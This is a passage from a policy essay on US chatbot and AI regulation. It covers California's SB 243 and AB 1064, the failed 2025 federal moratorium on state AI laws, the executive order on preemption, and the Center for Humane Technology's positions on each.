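- excessive sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot puts agreeing with the child above accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He supported its aims but feared it would effectively ban minors from using these tools, which he thought they needed to learn to use safely.

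The wording gave him some reason to worry, because no developer can show that a general-purpose chatbot will never be capable of encouraging disordered eating. Opponents also argued that a kind answer to a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real might break the rule on sycophancy. A duty to take reasonable steps against the same harms would have answered much of this objection, and it would have resembled the reasonable-design test in CHT's own liability framework.

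Neither Barcay nor CHT appears to have taken a public position on either California bill. The April and July 2025 committee analyses of SB 243 do not list CHT among the registered supporters or opponents. Dozens of groups signed letters supporting AB 1064, so CHT could have signed one without attracting notice. The Tech Justice Law Project, CHT's partner in the *Garcia* lawsuit, asked for amendments to AB 1064 in April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and later signed a letter supporting the bill. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* quotes that letter.

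### The November 2025 framework

CHT endorsed a framework on human-like AI in November 2025. It was probably the set of recommendations described in Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025), although Axios does not list CHT among the groups behind it. Those groups ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Family Policy Alliance.

The coalition wanted to limit chatbots that build relationships with users or otherwise behave like humans to adults. Human-like features would include anything a chatbot does that might make users think it is human or sentient, or that it has feelings and wants. Companies would have to check users' ages by reasonable means, and both injured people and public authorities could enforce the rules. Therapeutic chatbots might be exempt if a doctor supervised their use or regulators treated them as medical devices.

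That need not bar minors from all AI. A model law from Public Citizen would let companies offer minors a chatbot without the restricted features. A student could still get help with algebra from a chatbot that never said it cared about her. This answers part of Newsom's objection to AB 1064, if companies can remove the human-like behaviour reliably and at a reasonable cost.

### Breadth, speech and age checks

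Industry groups argued that SB 243 covered too much. TechNet, a trade association, and its allies asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews meets "social needs", and whether remembering earlier questions "sustains a relationship". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that social needs mean belonging, as in friendship, romance and family, and that people have fallen in love with ChatGPT too. The examples are persuasive, but a company still has to guess which chatbots a court would consider covered. TechNet also feared lawsuits over trivial glitches, such as a late reminder. That fear seems exaggerated, because a person can sue only if the violation injured them.

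The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to the spring version of the bill on free-speech grounds, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) quotes its arguments. EFF expected courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech must serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting how they could talk to adults. It accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling purpose but thought the required "protocol" was too vague.

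Dropping the rewards rule removed EFF's first objection, but also the bill's most direct limit on manipulative design. The second objection still partly applies, since under the final law a protocol includes, but is "not limited to", a crisis referral. The reminders are easier to defend because courts are usually more tolerant of factual notices in commerce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) added that AB 1064 would interfere with minors' own right to receive information, citing a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on video games.

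Age is the hardest practical problem. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that children need effective chatbot rules but opposes relying on age verification and vague definitions of harm. Age checks can require every user, including adults, to hand over personal information. SB 243 avoids this by protecting minors whose age the operator already knows, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Rules that covered everyone would solve both problems and suit Barcay's argument, which is not limited to children. But they would also restrict what adults can choose to use, and EFF's objection is strongest on that point.

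### New bills in 2026

Padilla followed SB 243 with SB 300. In January 2026 California's Senate Judiciary Committee described the new bill as an expansion of SB 243 that would tie operators' duties to "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. Haworth had criticised that phrase, and it seems unlikely to protect many more children than the existing word "knows". The bill would make a larger change to the rule on sexual content, requiring operators to prevent chatbots from producing explicit material or facilitating its exchange. The committee's summary does not limit this requirement to visual material. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he had promised to work with legislators on a new children's bill in 2026.

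According to Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions*, states including Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington have advanced bills on companion chatbots and similar systems. New York enacted a law before California's SB 243 that requires a protocol for handling suicide risk and notices that the user is talking to an AI.

Parents have also pressed Congress to act. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the *Garcia* lawsuit, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Hawley's GUARD Act would go much further than SB 243 by requiring age checks, barring AI companions for minors and creating criminal penalties. Axios noted that the bill resembled the coalition's November recommendations. CHT's guide also calls for restricting minors' access to human-like features, but it does not mention the GUARD Act. Sharing one of the bill's aims does not show that CHT supports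 its criminal penalties.

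## Whether Washington should stop states from regulating AI

Most of the chatbot rules described above are state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a proposal, usually called the moratorium, to make such laws unenforceable for ten years. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) opposed it, and has also opposed a later White House attempt to weaken state AI laws.

### What states could not have enforced

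The moratorium was section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, the budget measure known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last category was broad enough to include any process based on statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision.

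States could still have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also have enforced a law that met all of these conditions:

- its main purpose and effect was to help AI spread, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits;
- it placed no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI;
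- any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

Supporters said that ordinary law would therefore carry on as before. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, made this argument in their guide, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). They present the conditions as separate exceptions, so that a general consumer protection law would need to meet only the second. But the House joined the conditions with "and", so a law had to meet both. A law against deceptive advertising would fail the first, because it does not exist to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer note that courts may read unclear preemption clauses narrowly. Such a law might therefore have survived anyway, but states would have had to persuade a court that a general law does not "regulate" AI at all.

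California's SB 243, which became law later that year, requires companion chatbots to give minors certain reminders. The moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing that requirement, because it applies only to AI and carries no criminal penalty. The effect on lawsuits such as *Garcia* was less clear. Frazier and Thierer expected claims over defective products to continue. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the wording would block even suits over children's deaths, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

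### From the House to a 99 to 1 defeat

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29 to 24 on 14 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The full House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. The exception for criminal penalties was added late, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

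The Senate was considering the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, so a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws was vulnerable. In early June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, replaced the ban with a condition on federal money. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), states would have had to pause their AI rules to qualify for a share of $500 million in new broadband funding.

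Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that under the condition, the Commerce Department could also take back money it had already awarded. A state that accepted any of the new funds and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its share of the original $42.45 billion, which was about 85 times as large as the new funding. They also thought private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws.

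On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium.

| | House bill | Senate committee's version | Cruz-Blackburn compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| States affected | All | Those that took the new broadband money | Those that took the new broadband money |
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| Treatment of general laws | Uncertain | Exempt | Exempt if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

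The compromise named child online safety and the protection of a person's voice and likeness as examples of exempt laws. Blackburn wanted to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitations. But the condition about burdens seemed to apply to those examples too, a reading the Institute for Law & AI based partly on where a comma was placed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. A law written to stop AI imitations falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the Institute thought the ELVIS Act would probably not be exempt. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also warned that the government could pressure states into taking the money. In the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she added that the compromise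 could override state laws on automated marketing calls, some decades old.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The vote was less decisive than the margin suggests. Hendrix (2025) recounts in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that Cruz himself urged senators to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy first.

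Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had nevertheless objected to the moratorium. Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws or worried about losing broadband grants.

### CHT's part in the campaign

CHT supported a petition against the moratorium that had more than 60,000 signatures by mid-June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). It also signed two coalition letters in the last days of the fight. Signatories of the first, dated 27 June, warned that the moratorium would give AI companies "no rules, no accountability, and total control", a phrase also used in a release from Encode AI (2025), one of the organisers. Signatories of the second, dated 30 June, attacked the compromise, arguing that the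 promised exemptions would not protect laws written to deal with AI, because such laws burden AI by design.

CHT did not sign a May letter to the House, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), although its litigation partner, the Tech Justice Law Project, did. Barcay did not personally sign either June letter, and he appears to have made no public statement on preemption.

### The case for national rules

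Frazier and Thierer mainly argue that AI is a national market and that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for commerce between the states. A chatbot company in Ohio can have users in all 50 states. If each state writes its own definitions, reporting duties and audit rules, the company needs lawyers to help it comply with them all before it has earned much money. A large company can spread that cost over millions of customers, so rules meant to restrain the biggest AI companies could protect them from competition.

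Frazier and Thierer cite New York's RAISE Act and a similar proposal in Illinois, each of which would have required AI developers to file its own kinds of reports and undergo regular outside audits. They do not estimate what this would cost. They say it would burden smaller laboratories and startups most, but New York's bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. Their argument applies better to a broad law on hiring software or chatbots than to that bill.

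The precedents they cite are stronger. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In the 1990s it restricted state barriers to telecommunications and state taxes on internet access, without replacing every rule it displaced. If that approach helped the internet grow, a lack of new federal AI rules need not be a reason to keep state ones. The comparison is imperfect, because federal regulators continued to oversee airline safety after 1978, and a tax on internet access is very different from a chatbot that discusses suicide with a child. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, adds that early internet legislation often followed concrete evidence that state rules conflicted.

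Competition with other countries is the other main argument. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said a moratorium would give American innovation "a clear runway" and, in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, called restraint the most powerful AI policy available to Congress. Frazier and Thierer also linked conflicting state rules to competition with China. State rules could plausibly slow a company down, but supporters of a moratorium would need to show that they slow it enough to affect that competition, given other constraints such as the supply of chips and electricity.

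Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, joined Republicans in backing the moratorium even though he had signed one of the country's broadest AI laws.

### How far state laws conflict

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Thierer warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" in the R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. But most bills never become law, and a company has to obey only those that do. In 2025 all 50 states introduced AI legislation and 38 adopted some, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed preemption. Those figures don't measure how often the states' laws conflict.

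Two laws conflict directly only if a company cannot obey both. State laws overlap far more often than they conflict. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI and others to tell them when asked, while Maine requires clear disclosure where a chatbot might mislead a consumer. A company that always discloses clearly should have little trouble complying with either law. States also copy each other. Cantwell's office listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and the same 17 require some form of risk assessment. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) reports that six state attorneys general made this point in a letter to the Senate, calling worries about a patchwork overstated.

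Seventeen similar laws may still define profiling in 17 different ways, and companies have to check each one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium, accepts that preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler. A company can avoid much of the complexity by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but then legislators in California or New York are in effect making rules for people in Texas who never voted for them. That is probably the best argument for national rules, and it holds even if no state laws directly conflict.

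The evidence from 2025 supports a targeted law better than a moratorium. Congress could have set common definitions or a single reporting form while letting states decide what to require. The moratorium would have stopped enforcement of harmless and burdensome laws alike. The Senate's version would not even have made state laws uniform, because a state could have turned down the federal money and kept its laws.

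The case for common rules has grown stronger since Cruz was negotiating. With more states taking up chatbot bills in 2026, a company that wants to serve teenagers nationwide has more to keep track of.

### Whether Congress has offered a substitute

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) bases its argument more on federal inaction than on any particular state law. It made the argument most fully in the unsigned *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* in December 2025, saying that states were providing the safeguards people needed while federal policymakers were still working on national standards. CHT also said that Americans had learned from social media what happens when manipulative technology spreads without rules, and that states could lead in protecting consumers.

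The first half of that argument is strong. The House offered no new federal protections in exchange for the ten-year moratorium. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the moratorium would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". In a statement from Common Sense Media (2025), its head, James Steyer, said that Congress had passed only one AI safety law. Ten years would also have been a very long wait for this technology, since ChatGPT was less than three years old.

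Frazier and Thierer reply that existing law fills the gap. Federal agencies can act against deception and discrimination, and courts can hear claims about defective products. These laws matter, as *Garcia* showed, but they mostly work after somebody has been hurt, and they do not clearly require a company to refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line. Many are also state laws, so their value as a substitute depends on the same disputed wording about general laws.

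The history of social media supports acting early, but CHT gives no example of a state law that made social media safer. Without one, that history is stronger evidence that a lack of rules does harm than that states can write good ones.

CHT's position allows it to support federal law. It welcomed the AI LEAD Act, which would set national liability rules but let states go further. The act would address CHT's complaint about missing safeguards, but it would do much less for a company that wants one set of rules.

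### The defence bill and the executive order

Efforts to stop states from regulating AI continued after the Senate vote. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes the vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium, but also describes lasting pressure to move authority from the states to Washington. By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump backed preemption on social media the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025).

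More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress opposing preemption in the defence bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. More than 250 organisations did the same, as Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced. CHT did not sign the organisations' letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill.

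Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. States may keep enforcing their AI laws unless a court stops them or valid federal law displaces them.

The order can still discourage states from regulating AI. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The task force would need to convince a judge that a law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute. But even a weak lawsuit costs a state money to defend, and a legislature that depends on federal grants may decide that a bill is not worth the risk.

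Trump also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains. He told them not to propose overriding state protections for children.

CHT responded the next day, calling the order a threat to public safety. It said the order would create "a vacuum for accountability" because the White House had no national framework ready to replace state laws. It cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, along with fraud and worries about jobs. CHT was right that no replacement existed, but "vacuum" goes too far, since the order left every state law in force. CHT also did not mention the planned exception for child safety, even though its strongest examples concerned that issue. Its warning is more convincing as a prediction about what states would be willing to pass under threat of lawsuits and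 lost funding.

### The proposals of 2026

The White House's recommendations to Congress, published on 20 March 2026, cover seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property, free speech, jobs and preemption. They ask Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws, especially those that "impose undue burdens" or concern matters better suited to the federal government, according to Lawfare. The recommendations create no legal duties by themselves, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes, and state laws remain in force until Congress acts.

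By then many supporters of preemption had accepted part of their opponents' argument. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Barcay's podcast guest Sam Hammond is chief economist, described a new consensus that Congress should not preempt state AI laws without a national framework. In *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the foundation welcomed the White House proposal as the beginning of such a framework. The dispute therefore shifted from whether federal law should replace state law to how much protection the replacement must provide.

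The two sides remained far apart on that question. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Cruz supported the framework. Cantwell said it "identifies key areas to address". Government Technology reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, called it a "half-measure" that failed to address companies' accountability. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and let some of them avoid federal rules through a testing programme. The group's president called the plan "Mad Max for the AI industry", according to MacKenzie in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. CHT does not appear to have commented on the framework, although the White House's opposition to open-ended liability conflicts with CHT's main proposal for AI law.

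Critics also accused the administration of pressuring individual legislatures. In the Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*, Michael Kleinman claimed that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had tried to block a child-safety bill in Utah. The Institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, but if his claim is accurate, the White House was resisting the kind of state law that the executive order had promised to spare.

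Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, compares three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most powerful AI systems: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. The proposals would answer the objection that Washington offers nothing in return for state protections, but they would leave companies with much of the patchwork that Frazier and Thierer wanted Congress to remove.
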